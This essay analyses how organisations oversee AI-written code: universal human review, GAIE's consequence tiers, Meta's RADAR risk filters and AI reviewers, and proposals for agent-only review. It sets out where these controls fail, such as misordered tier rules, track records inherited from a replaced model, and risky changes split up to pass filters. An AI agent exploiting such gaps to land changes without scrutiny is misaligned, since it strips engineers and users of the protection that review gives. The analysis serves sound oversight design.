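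All of this evidence is self-reported. The researchers did not record how often developers used each tool, whether anyone committed the generated code, or how heavily they edited it first. The pilot therefore cannot show how many wrong changes the engineers caught or whether the assistant made review faster.

### Filtering out bad code before review

Engineers can approve every change without reading every draft. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025), a study by Volvo Cars and two Swedish universities, puts three automatic checks before human review. The code must compile, run, and pass every test in a driving simulator. Engineers then review the best candidates, with a test report attached.

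The researchers asked six models to write four driving functions, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-4 produced 20 passing versions of a simple braking function, 18 of a lane change, 6 of adaptive cruise control and 1 of an emergency lane change to avoid a collision. The filter would have reduced an engineer's reading from 80 drafts to 45, and from 40 to 7 on the two harder functions. Current models would probably pass more often, so the filter would remove fewer drafts. The test code was in Python, which the researchers chose partly because it is unsuitable for the final vehicle software.

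The researchers compiled a catalogue of the failures to show reviewers what to look for. Some programs put the car into reverse when the instructions called for braking. Others requested one lane change too many and sent the car off the road, or treated the first car in a list as the one ahead. Most models produced programs that didn't handle two cars travelling at the same speed, and so divided by zero when calculating the time to a collision. Some programs ran properly but changed lanes too late because the model had chosen a poor safety distance. That fault is hard to spot by reading the code alone, because the right value comes from regulations, tuning or the company's expertise.

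The researchers also suggest slipping failed programs into the review queue, to keep engineers from becoming complacent and to test whether they notice the faults. A team could then estimate its miss rate directly. If reviewers approved 6 of 20 planted faults, the estimate would be 30%. A sample that small leaves wide uncertainty, however, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

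Much the same team let GPT-4 try to repair its own code in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, Andersson and colleagues, 2025). After each simulation, a program described the failures in plain English, and GPT-4 had one chance to correct them. Of 20 corrections to the emergency lane change, five passed more tests than the original code. Six did worse because they no longer ran in some or all of the scenarios. The system retested each correction and kept the better version, so reviewers would not have received those six.

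The team then showed a recorded demonstration to 11 experts at two carmakers. All rated the tool useful or very useful but insisted that people still review production code. One explained that the model lacks the wider context in which a function will operate. The experts also noted that human-written code has similar faults, and recommended the same tests and reviews for both. Three agreed that generated code takes a lot of effort to review, although they found it no harder to read than a colleague's. The researchers suggest that the difficulty may be volume, since a model can quickly produce large amounts of code with no guarantee that it meets even minimum standards.

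### Whether engineers can review everything

The main objection to approving every change is that there are too many changes. The 48,900 repairs in the earlier example, all in a single module, would take one engineer about a year (1,630 hours) to approve at two minutes each, or about five years at ten minutes each. Time for review is short outside the car industry too. Cawley (2026), in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, reports on a study which found that verification has not kept pace with the spread of AI-generated code.

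The burden is greater if only senior engineers may approve changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported in 2026 that Amazon had introduced such a rule for its less experienced engineers after a series of outages. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026) and said none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

Some developers have responded by no longer reading the code. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, discusses a July 2026 post in which Robert C. Martin, a well-known author on code quality, said he read none of his agents' code. Martin wrote that this was the only way to benefit from their productivity, and that he relied on extensive tests and other constraints. Seemann first asked how anyone could then know that the code was correct, but he conceded that reading it was never foolproof either. He adds that Martin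 has since walked back his use of that set-up.

Those who want an engineer to approve every change reply that tools should reduce the work each review takes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a change arrives without a rationale, test evidence, context or a clear owner. The remedy is for the change's author or the tool to supply these before review. However, the study relies on what reviewers said about their own decisions and does not establish which kinds of evidence save them time. Extra material can also add to the work. Some respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* said they had to "review the AI review" as well as the code.

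Under the escalation rule, cheaper reviews make more changes worth reviewing. But the saving isn't worth it if engineers start relying on the attached report to approve changes. Suppose better evidence cuts the cost of a review from $60 to $6, but the miss rate for the braking function rises from 50% to 90%, and 1 repair in 100 is wrong. Each review then saves $54 but adds $24,000 of expected harm.

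How much a tool can safely shorten a review depends on the repair. For the U suffix, the tool could compile the program with and without the edit and attach the comparison. If the machine code is identical, an engineer could approve hundreds of suffixes in a few minutes, but the approval would record who is responsible while adding hardly any safety. For the null check, the tool could list every caller and show where each one sets the pointer. The engineer would still have to decide whether the check is needed and what the function should do if the pointer is null.

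## The case for sorting changes by consequence

If engineers have to approve every change, reviewing edits to a logging script leaves them less time to review edits to a braking function. Supporters of sorting by consequence would give each change only as much oversight as its potential damage warrants. They would set the rules before anyone writes the code, so that the level of oversight doesn't depend on how convincing the finished patch looks or how capable the model is.

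In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) note that an employee may be fully able to do a task and still need approval first. They treat an AI agent's capability as an upper limit on its autonomy, and set the actual limit by the possible harm, whether people can undo the action, and who is accountable. The OCC (2026), a US banking regulator, likewise suggests in a framework for its bank examiners that a simple agent able to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the OCC's framework creates no enforceable requirements.

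Amazon may have applied the same idea to its online store. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary measures that made it harder to change about 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments. Amazon disputes parts of the reporting.

### Four dimensions and three tiers

Kang's Governed AI-Assisted Engineering framework, or GAIE, is the most fully specified version of this position. It describes each coding task on four dimensions:

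- **Regulatory impact:** whether the code affects a "strategic" function, meaning one for which a regulator requires human oversight.
- **Customer proximity:** whether the code affects customers directly, supports customer-facing systems indirectly, or is purely internal.
- **Reversibility:** whether the organisation can roll back the deployed code without harming customers.
- **Data sensitivity:** whether the task involves personal, business or public data.

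The word "strategic" comes from the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI, which applies it to decisions such as approving loans, new accounts and transfers. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, the policy matches the degree of human oversight to risk and impact. The policy covers AI used in such decisions, and Kang extends it to AI that writes the code behind them, a reading that no regulator has validated.

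In Tier 1, the AI agent stops before writing anything. A person approves or changes the proposed approach, and a person authorises deployment at the end. In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code by itself, but a person must approve its deployment. Tier 3 has no human approval, only monitoring after deployment and escalation if something looks wrong. Kang illustrates the tiers with an imaginary bank:

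| Task | Regulatory impact | Customer proximity | Reversible | Data | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the credit approval threshold | Strategic | Direct | No | Personal | 1 |
| Restructure a money-laundering check | Strategic | Indirect | Partly | Personal | 1 |
| Update the mobile transfer screen | Not strategic | Direct | Yes | Business | 2 |
| Limit how often customers' software can send requests | Not strategic | Direct | Yes | Business | 2 |
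| Add a field to internal logs | Not strategic | Internal | Yes | Public | 3 |
| Set up a build pipeline for testing | Not strategic | Internal | Yes | Public | 3 |

An algorithm assigns the tier by going through these rules in order and stopping at the first that applies:

1. A strategic task goes to Tier 1.
2. A directly customer-facing task goes to Tier 2.
3. An indirectly customer-facing task goes to Tier 2 if it involves personal data or is irreversible.
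4. If confidence in the task's description is below a set threshold, the task goes to Tier 1.
5. If the code is one step from a strategic function in the map of software dependencies, the task goes to Tier 1. If the path is longer, it goes to Tier 2.
6. Everything else goes to Tier 3.

### Testing the rules

Kang sketches proofs of three properties, but the algorithm has only one of them, totality. Every task gets exactly one tier because rule 6 catches whatever is left.

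Monotonicity means that raising a task's risk on any dimension never loosens its oversight. The rules don't always meet this condition. For example, an internal tool might call the loan-approval service directly, and rule 5 puts a change to that tool in Tier 1. If the bank opens the tool to customers and nothing else changes, rule 2 applies first and the same change drops to Tier 2. Nobody then has to approve the approach before the agent writes the code, even though the task matters more. The proof sketch assumes that the rules run from the strictest tier to the loosest, but rules 4 and 5, which can assign Tier 1, come after rules 2 and 3, which can assign Tier 2. Monotonicity does hold for tasks with confident descriptions and no path to a strategic function.

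Fail-safety means that a task never gets too little oversight if its description is correct or if the system detects its own uncertainty. Suppose the system records a change to a payment screen as non-strategic, but with low confidence. Rule 4 covers this situation, but rule 2 sends every customer-facing task to Tier 2 before the confidence check runs. If the change is actually strategic, it misses the stricter review.

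The rules also have a gap for internal work. Permanently deleting old records from an internal database is irreversible and may involve personal data, but rule 3 covers only tasks with some connection to customers. If the description is confident and the code has no path to a strategic function, a script that does this runs in Tier 3. This contradicts Kang's account of Tier 3 as the tier for tasks with low impact on every dimension.

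Applying every rule and keeping the strictest result fixes the first two failures. When a task's risk rises on any dimension, each rule that applied to it either still applies or is replaced by one at least as strict, so the strictest result can't become looser. A low-confidence description leads to Tier 1 whatever the other rules produce.

| Task | Printed algorithm | Strictest result |
|---|---|---|
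| Internal, one step from a strategic function | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Customer-facing, one step from a strategic function | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Customer-facing, low confidence | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Internal and irreversible, no strategic link | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

The last row doesn't change because no rule covers it. It needs a new rule, such as sending every irreversible change to at least Tier 2.

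The repair makes the framework stricter. The mobile transfer screen probably calls the service that approves transfers, and the Thai policy counts that service as strategic. Under the repaired rules, a person would therefore have to approve the plan before an agent added a date filter to that screen. A bank might reasonably find this excessive and narrow rule 5, but it would be doing so openly.

Kang acknowledges that no ordering of the rules helps if the description is confident but wrong. If a bank forgets to list a function as strategic, the classifier will make confident mistakes about it. Kang recommends first running the classifier without enforcing its results and comparing them with human judgement, which should expose some of these errors.

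### What the speed estimate assumes

Kang estimates that GAIE preserves 84 to 97% of the "velocity" of AI coding without oversight, with a central figure of 91%. These numbers come from a model because no organisation had supplied deployment data. Each cell in the table gives the assumed share of tasks in a tier and their speed relative to AI coding without oversight.

| Tier | Conservative | Moderate | Optimistic |
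|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | 60% of tasks at 95% speed | 70% at 98% | 80% at 100% |
| Tier 2 | 25% at 80% | 20% at 85% | 15% at 90% |
| Tier 1 | 15% at 45% | 10% at 55% | 5% at 65% |
| Weighted average | 83.8% | 91.1% | 96.8% |

Kang contrasts this with 45 to 65% if people closely supervised every task. That range is the assumed Tier 1 speed applied to all the work, so the advantage of sorting is an untested assumption of the model. Averaging speeds also slightly overstates the result. A task at 55% speed takes 1.8 times as long, and if equal-sized tasks follow one another, averaging the times gives an overall speed of 78 to 96%, with a central figure of 88%.

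The share of work in each tier matters more, because sorting by consequence relieves reviewers only where much of the code is relatively harmless. Under the moderate assumptions, the repaired rules would lower the average saving only from 91% to 85%, even if they moved every Tier 2 task to Tier 1. But a team whose code is all safety-critical would have every task in Tier 1 and save nothing. This could be true of Woven by Toyota's driver-assistance module.

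Reviewing everything may also be more practical than Kang suggests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the payments company Stripe, which reports merging more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week after human review. That figure doesn't measure how carefully people read them. Hsu and colleagues would reject an organisation's claim about an agent's level of autonomy if they could see from its approval logs that people were accepting changes by reflex.

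### How tasks move between tiers

Under GAIE, a type of task can move to a less strict tier after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, with no anomalies and a rejection rate below 5%, if compliance staff approve. It returns to a stricter tier immediately after an anomaly, a security incident, a change in regulation, an expansion of its scope or a new link to a strategic function.

It makes sense for review requirements to be easier to tighten than to loosen, because a needless review wastes time while a missing one can cause harm. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes the same asymmetry for an agent's individual skills. The agent needs both evidence of competence and a recorded human decision to gain autonomy in a skill, but loses it automatically when quality falls.

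Promotion, however, sorts changes by track record instead of consequence. A faulty credit rule could do as much damage after 20 clean deployments as before them. The deployments add evidence only about the error rate, and 20 successes are weak evidence about rare failures. A bank that wants consequence to remain decisive therefore needs a rule that credit-approval code can never move into Tier 3, however clean its record.

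A clean record also depends partly on the model that produced it. Kang's list of reasons to tighten oversight doesn't include replacing the model. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind agents' work, would rerun old tasks and automatically reduce an agent's autonomy if, for example, a model upgrade made the agent's results worse. Hsu and colleagues similarly hold that a model update can narrow or cancel earlier assurances.

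Teams can also decide how much autonomy to give an agent without using a formula. In an example from *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a team lets an agent update software dependencies on its own but requires a human-approved plan for any change to the login code. After a quarter, the updates have had no incidents, but two login changes have raised serious questions. The team revises the first setting and keeps the second. It records both decisions alongside the code so that they don't depend on individual habits.

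### A backlog sorted into task families

Calboreanu (2026), in *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration*, describes a working system at the Swift Group, an American company. The system manages about 1,600 outstanding work items through Jira, a widely used task tracker. The items fall into seven families, including security, operations and certification. About 120 fix plans set out what each kind of action requires, how to verify it and when to involve a person.

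To give a family more autonomy, the operator must change its configuration through an explicit policy change, update the fix plan and check it again against an analysis of possible failures. Unlike GAIE, the system has no fixed number of successes for promotion. A failure triggers a return to the earlier policy.

Even within an approved family, the system may merge a change automatically only if its item has a confidence score of at least 0.83. Items scoring from 0.50 up to 0.83 go to human review, and those with lower scores go back to intake. The score measures how closely two descriptions match, with 60% of the weight on similar sequences of text and 40% on shared words. It helps the system match an item to the right ticket, but a wrong patch for a perfectly matched ticket could still reach 0.83.

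The system also sorts changes by size. Those under 50 lines get standard review, changes of 50 to 200 lines get extra verification, and a person must review anything longer. Both the U suffix and the null check would count as small changes, although either can alter what a program does.

The results are modest. Of ten security tickets, Calboreanu counts six as autonomous, two as manual and two as closed by policy decisions, but people edited the code in two of the six. The other four needed only automated tools and a fixed way of reading their output. All 152 runs in the first evaluation succeeded only in that none ended in an unrecoverable state, which measures the system's stability, not whether its changes were correct.

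The company later extended autonomous execution to two more families, one with 442 tickets. It also switched from GPT-5.4 to Claude during the study. Calboreanu argues that safety comes from the surrounding controls, not the model. This is persuasive for a rule such as mandatory review above 200 lines, which works the same way with any model, but less persuasive for a family's record of success, which the new model did not produce.

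### The suffix and the null check

Kang suggests that other industries could use the four dimensions by replacing the list of regulated functions. A carmaker might list every ASIL D function as strategic. Both running examples would then go to Tier 1 in the engine controller. This is useful for the null check, because the repair involves a design decision. But an engineer would also have to approve both the plan and the deployment for adding a U suffix to 0x80000000, which does not change the program's behavior.

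In an internal reporting tool, both repairs would go to Tier 3 and nobody would review them. Suppose 10% of the null checks in that tool are wrong and, as in the earlier example, a wrong repair costs $6,000, a review costs $60 and reviewers miss half of the errors. Changes then cost an average of $600 each without review and $360 with it. The possible damage is small enough for Tier 3, but these repairs are wrong so often that review is still worth paying for.

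The rules assign a tier before the patch exists, so the tier doesn't depend on whether the repair is correct. Within the same function, adding a suffix to 0x80000000 and adding one to 0x7FFFFFFF get the same tier, although the second change can reverse a comparison. Under Tier 1, a person always looks at both changes but may miss the difference.

Reversibility also depends on which step a team is grading. Zheng and colleagues count committing code as reversible, unlike sending commands to a chemical plant. An engineer can easily undo a bad null check while it is only in the shared code, but undoing the commit doesn't fix cars that already have it. A carmaker could therefore grade merging and release separately, letting a tool merge such fixes automatically while an engineer approves each release.

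Even then, the carmaker would have to decide which suffixes the tool may merge. It could use the compiler comparison suggested earlier, or estimate the risk from how similar changes have turned out.

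## The case for sorting changes by predicted risk and track record

A company that makes thousands of code changes a week soon learns which kinds cause trouble. Supporters of sorting by predicted risk would use that history to identify new changes that are very likely to be safe and accept them without review, so that reviewers have more time for the rest. Unlike sorting by consequence, this approach can treat two edits to the same function differently.

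The argument depends on reviewers being scarce. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), engineers at Uber waited three hours for a first review in 2024 and nine hours in 2026. Some completed reviews are also superficial. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web-hosting company Vercel reports that people had approved more than half of the changes in one large codebase without leaving a comment.

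Many changes already skip review without anyone having judged their risk. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that between 43% and 56% of AI agents' pull requests that changed both a program and its deployment infrastructure were merged without human review. A risk-based policy would normally send such changes to a human reviewer, because a bad edit to the deployment pipeline can disable the tests that should catch it.

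### The Diff Risk Score

Meta predicts risk with its Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a proposed change (a "diff") is to cause a production incident, such as an outage that affects users. Meta developed the score to relax its code freezes, which stopped engineers from landing changes during busy periods such as Black Friday. For a time, experts had listed the parts of the codebase to freeze, but this blocked harmless changes as well as risky ones.

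*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compares several versions of the risk score. The version then in use was a simple statistical model with about a dozen inputs, including the number of files changed, the author's experience and past incidents in the same file. The code itself was not an input, so the model might flag a change that only added a comment to a file with past incidents. The best replacement was a language model that took as input the change itself, its title and its test plan. Meta trained it on past changes, labelled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 otherwise. A new change's score is the probability that the model assigns to the label 1.

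The researchers tested the models on 181,052 changes from 2023, a period with 305 incidents. The table, calculated from their percentages, shows how the best model ranked the changes.

| Group by predicted risk | Changes | Incidents | Incidents per 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 18,105 | 129 | 71 |
| Next 40% | 72,421 | 141 | 19 |
| Safest 50% | 90,526 | 35 | 4 |

The ranking was useful, but 35 incidents still came from the half with the lowest predicted risk. Meta (2025) reports that the score let engineers land more than 10,000 changes, with minimal effect on production, during a 2024 event that would previously have required a freeze.

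Reviewers can't tell from a risk score alone where to look. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, tried highlighting the two blocks of code with the highest attention weights, a rough sign of which text influenced the model. In 54% of cases, the highlights covered the lines that experts blamed for an outage, and reviewers had to read only 26% of the changed lines on average. A reviewer who read only the highlighted code would miss the fault in almost half of the cases.

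### How a change passes through RADAR

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) combines the score with several other filters. A change that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer.

A change's route depends on who or what wrote it. Automated sources include scripts and RACER, Meta's AI tool for well-defined jobs such as removing dead code or fixing analyser warnings. Each kind of job has a prepared prompt, which Meta calls a runbook. At the time of the study, RACER landed about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

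Eligibility rules then exclude open-source code, code that needs extra reviewers and code under financial-reporting controls. If a change comes from an automated source, Meta must have approved that source for use with RADAR. A human author needs a suitable role or enough experience, and must belong to an on-call rota. Unfinished changes and those that a reviewer has already rejected do not qualify.

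RADAR then compares the risk score with a cut-off that depends on the source.

| Source | What Meta checks in advance | Risk score required | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified script | The script | None | No |
| Script that uses a language model | Its configuration | Safest 20% by default | Yes |
| RACER runbook | Its record over 60 days | Safest 20%, or safest 50% if trusted | Yes |
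| Human author | Role, experience and on-call cover | Safest 5% by default | Yes |

Changes written by people face the strictest cut-off. This is reasonable if their work is more varied, since a runbook makes the same kind of edit repeatedly. Each part of the company can also set its own cut-offs. One has loosened its cut-off for automated sources so much that the risk score has almost no effect on their changes, which leaves more of the decision to the AI reviewer.

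The AI reviewer is a language model that sorts each code edit into safe or risky categories. Formatting, new tests, dead-code removal and defensive programming count as safe, while logic errors, security flaws, performance problems and large structural changes count as risks. The model accepts a change only if every edit is in a safe category, it finds no risk signal, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A new null check would probably count as defensive programming, even though a check that silently returns can leave an old result in place. The model could accept such a repair if it doesn't detect the logic error.

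The last checks in the sequence are deterministic and do not rely on a model's judgement. An AI-written change that passes every check then waits until its veto period ends before it ships, while human authors can ship immediately.

### Approving a transformation once

Fully specified scripts are exempt from scoring and AI review because their rules determine every edit. An engineer who has checked a script that reorders imports knows what it will do to the next file. A language model can produce different edits from the same prompt, so approving the prompt does not ensure that the next edit is right.

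A script that adds the U suffix only to constants the compiler already treats as unsigned could qualify for this kind of approval, because none of its edits would change a value or a type. Prompting a model to fix Rule 7.2 violations would not qualify, because the model might also add the suffix to 0x7FFFFFFF, which is signed. The engineer still has to check the script's conditions carefully, since an error in them would lead to the same mistake in every file.

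The backup company Rewind applies a looser version of the idea. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) gives the example of an internal library whose every release triggers one-line version updates in dozens of services. North considers AI-only review most defensible here, because the library has already passed its own tests. The edit is mechanical, but its effect is less certain than the effect of reordering imports, because the new version could still break a service that uses the library in a way the library's tests do not cover.

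### What a clean record shows

A RACER runbook qualifies for RADAR if, over the previous 60 days, it has caused no incidents, had few reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) and few human rejections, and landed a minimum number of changes. Meta caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, and it denylists some runbooks that target sensitive areas and some that have caused incidents. RADAR also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that AI does not alter the test infrastructure unsupervised.

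Requiring no incidents is a weaker filter than it seems. Liu and colleagues put the share of Meta's changes that cause outages at about 2 in 1,000. A runbook with exactly that risk has an 82% chance of landing 100 changes without an outage, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that a runbook is safer than average. If reverts and rejections are more common than outages, they are more informative, because a short record can then reveal a problem.

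Adams and colleagues note that when two runbooks make identical transformations, RADAR may block the one with a history of reverts. They present this as an advantage of judging each runbook separately. But if the transformations are identical, the difference in the runbooks' records must come from the code they edited or from chance.

A runbook can also have a clean record partly because reviewers caught its faults before they reached production. People normally review a runbook's changes before it qualifies for RADAR. The rejection rate should reflect the faults they caught, but only if it includes changes that reviewers corrected. People revised 41% of RACER's landed changes, so a runbook might have few outright rejections and still depend on human corrections.

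As with Kang's promotions, the track record may also come from a model that is no longer in use. Stark (2026) reports in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* that the coding company Ona treats a change of model as a material change to its approval policy. A 60-day window eventually drops old evidence, but for the first weeks after a switch, most of the record would still come from the previous model.

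### RADAR's results

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, handling as many as 25,000 in a day. Adams and colleagues report that the landed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the production incident rate.

These rates cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not land. If all the incidents came from changes it landed, the rate per landed change was 1.6 times as high, or about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, assuming all of those landed.

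During the rollout, Meta moved the risk cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, but Adams and colleagues give no approval rate from before the move. They say that safety did not suffer, but their incident and revert rates cover the whole period, so the average could hide a rise in incidents after the move. In the 2023 figures, the safest half of changes had few incidents, but the figures do not show how those incidents were spread within that half.

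The researchers also report that the median time to close a change fell by over 330%. A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figure must mean something else. DX's *what are code reviews even for* reads it as 3.3 times faster, which is a reduction of about 70%. If it instead means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction is about 77%. Either reduction would be large, although small, routine changes would probably close faster under any system.

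### Why the low incident rate proves less than it seems

RADAR picks changes that would rarely cause incidents anyway, so a low incident rate doesn't show that skipping review is harmless. In an illustration by Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 20 of a company's 10,000 changes cause incidents, the riskiest 1,000 include 12 of them, and the other 9,000 include 8, or about 0.9 per 1,000. The incident rate in the second group is roughly one thirteenth of the rate in the first, and that gap would exist even if people reviewed every change in both groups with equal care.

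Meta's 2023 data show the same effect. Peer review was then a normal step before deployment, yet the safest half of the changes had about one eighth of the incident rate of the other half. RADAR selects more strictly because it adds eligibility rules and an AI reviewer. Suppose its changes would have had one hundredth of the ordinary incident rate with human review. Skipping the review could then double their incidents and still produce the rate Meta reports, one fiftieth of the ordinary one.

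The absolute rate is more useful to Meta than the comparison. If ordinary changes cause 2 incidents per 1,000, one fiftieth of that is 4 per 100,000, and even a perfect reviewer could prevent at most those 4. At $60 each, reviewing 100,000 changes would cost $6 million, so preventing incidents would justify the reviews only if the average incident cost more than $1.5 million. With the higher rate per landed change, that threshold is about $930,000. Meta could therefore reasonably skip these reviews without knowing how much they would have helped, as long as its average incident costs less than that and its filters keep working.

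This is the best argument for sorting by predicted risk, but it depends on the cost of a failure. If the average incident cost $6 million, as in the braking example, paying $60 for a review would be worthwhile even if the reviewer missed half of the faults. Incident counts also leave out smaller bugs, and including their cost would make review worthwhile even if each incident cost less.

### The missing comparison

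A better test would randomly assign changes that had passed every filter to either human review or automatic landing. The two groups would start with the same average risk, so a difference in incidents would show what human review adds. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

Such a trial would need about 1.2 million changes in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4 incidents per 100,000 changes to 2. It would be easier to have people review a few thousand randomly chosen eligible changes and count the serious faults they find. This would miss the faults that reviewers overlook, but that is acceptable because the purpose is to measure what they catch.

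Meta has run randomised trials of code review on its riskiest changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues followed 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% for five weeks. For a random half, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to land the change without approval from that reviewer or another suitable one. Authors could bypass the warning. They abandoned 13% more changes in this half than in the other, and 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk cut-off. Processing time rose by less than 0.5%.

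These results support the claim that extra attention to risky changes makes a difference. However, the trial did not measure incidents, and a lower score does not necessarily mean a safer change, because authors may have made edits that lowered the score more than the actual risk.

Adams and colleagues offer one piece of evidence on what human reviewers would have added. Experts examined every incident from RADAR's changes and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, although the footnote's wording is unclear. If ordinary changes cause 2 incidents per 1,000, there would have been about 21 incidents to examine. The finding is encouraging, but it is a judgement made after the fact inside the company that built the system, and it leaves out faults that never became incidents.

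The researchers list further reasons for caution. Engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, or revert a change only as a precaution. When several changes land close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a problem. The eligibility rules and the mix of changes also shifted during the rollout. Other companies may lack Meta's extensive automated tests and gradual software releases.

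### Similar systems elsewhere

Vercel has come closest to making the missing comparison. A language model labels each change as high or low risk, and low-risk changes can merge without a human reviewer. Engineers reverted none of the 671 changes merged this way, compared with two (0.39%) of the 513 low-risk changes that people chose to review anyway. With only 671 changes, the true revert rate without review could still be as high as 0.6%, so the data do not rule out that skipping review raises reverts by half. Review was also voluntary, and if authors asked for it when they felt unsure, the reviewed changes were riskier to begin with.

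Vercel had one rollback that involved an incident. The model had correctly labelled the change high risk, but a human reviewer then approved it and the fault got through.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports a more striking difference, but it is weaker evidence. The customer-service software company approves over 19% of its changes automatically. Engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes, against 5.39% of those written by people. These figures compare changes by who wrote them, not by who reviewed them. AI agents drive more than 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the work people still do by hand may be unusually difficult.

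Tracking the revert rate for all changes avoids part of this problem, because moving easy changes between groups cannot improve the overall rate. Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, reports that at Assembled, another customer-support software company, automatic approvals grew to 43% of merged changes while reverts stayed at 0.8% of all changes. But refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, grew 7.5-fold, and if those changes were easy, they could have hidden a higher revert rate among other changes. Wang cautions that this was not a randomised trial and that the period was too short to be conclusive.

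Rewind first ran its AI reviewer for a week without letting it decide anything. During that week and the first week of live use, people agreed with about 99% of the AI approvals they reviewed. This suggests that they would rarely have stopped those changes, but it does not show that the changes were correct, because people and the AI may have missed the same faults. Rewind also requires a person to merge any machine-written change.

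Ona's median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, but Stark gives figures only for speed, not for reverts or incidents. A person still clicks the merge button, which records who released the change but does not require anyone to read it.

Amazon Prime Video plans to use predicted risk to add human attention, not to remove it. The best-scoring model in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) found 79% of the changes that had caused incidents, and 93% of its warnings were correct. Every risky change the model finds is a gain if engineers use its warnings as an extra check, but if they reviewed only the changes with warnings, they would overlook the 21% of incident-causing changes that it missed.

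Kurup and colleagues also found that the number of lines changed predicted risk poorly, and that code complexity predicted it much better. Yet Assembled and Ona refuse automatic approval to changes of 1,000 lines or more, and Intercom rejects large changes too. North argues that size and risk are different. A 12-line database edit can lock a huge table and take a service down, while 3,000 lines of regenerated code may be harmless. A size limit makes more sense as a way to keep changes small enough for a reviewer, human or machine, to understand in full.

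### How people respond to the rules

When a policy rewards certain changes with fast approval, engineers produce more of them. Wang found that they added test evidence and split large changes into smaller ones so that each part was more likely to qualify. Stark saw a similar move towards smaller changes. This can improve the code but also make the risk prediction less accurate. A risky change may look safe when divided into ten small ones, especially if the fault lies in how the parts work together. Assembled tracks each engineer's approval rate partly to see whether anyone is gaming the approval process.

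Review also teaches people about each other's code, and automatic approval removes some of that learning. Adams and colleagues think the trade-off is worthwhile for now, because the changes that RADAR handles differ from those that people usually review, but they warn that this may change as automation spreads. Reviewers who see only the hardest changes may also know less about the surrounding code when they judge those changes. At Vercel, people still chose to review 43% of low-risk changes, and some teams did so to share knowledge and work together.

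## The case for automated reviewers in place of people

Meta's RADAR lets a language model accept a change, but only after other filters have rated it low risk. Monperrus would make automated review normal for most changes. One AI agent would write the code and an independent agent would review it. People would step in only when the agents report uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold.

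### The argument and its evidence

Monperrus lists four purposes of code review: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge, and keeping a team aware of changes to its code. According to the paper, agents can now serve all four at lower cost. A human reviewer usually reads the edited lines, while an agent can also search the whole codebase and its history, write a fix, and run the tests.

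The paper also argues that having people review AI-written code is a dead end. Such code can look right and still contain subtle errors, and finding them takes more effort than reviewers can give, so they approve changes because the code looks plausible and the tests pass. The review queue also grows as the agents get faster. Developers at large companies spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and Monperrus thinks this no longer provides real assurance.

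The paper contains no new experiment. Its premises rest on earlier work of several kinds.

| Premise | Main evidence cited | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can understand and fix real code | SWE-bench scores | Writing patches that pass tests |
| Agents find the defects that reviewers look for | Studies from 2022 and 2023 | AI-written review comments |
| Human reviewers miss deep logical faults | Studies at Microsoft from 2013 and 2015 | Human review, before AI agents |
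| People approve agents' code without real scrutiny | The 2015 study | Human review, before AI agents |
| Human review costs too much | Studies of working time and delays | Human review |

The most impressive numbers, the SWE-bench scores, show that an agent can write a patch that passes a project's tests, not that it can notice when such a patch is wrong, as a reviewer must. The evidence on AI review is older and harder to interpret. Many benchmarks score a model by how well its comments match those of human reviewers, which can penalise it for reporting a real bug that the people missed. The claim that reviewers approve agents' code carelessly relies on a study older than the agents, although the rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues observed give it some support.

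Monperrus leaves people in charge of high-risk and regulated code, new architecture, and changes that depend on requirements the agents have not seen. These exceptions cover most safety-critical code, so Monperrus may disagree less with Koide and colleagues about a brake controller than the paper's title suggests.

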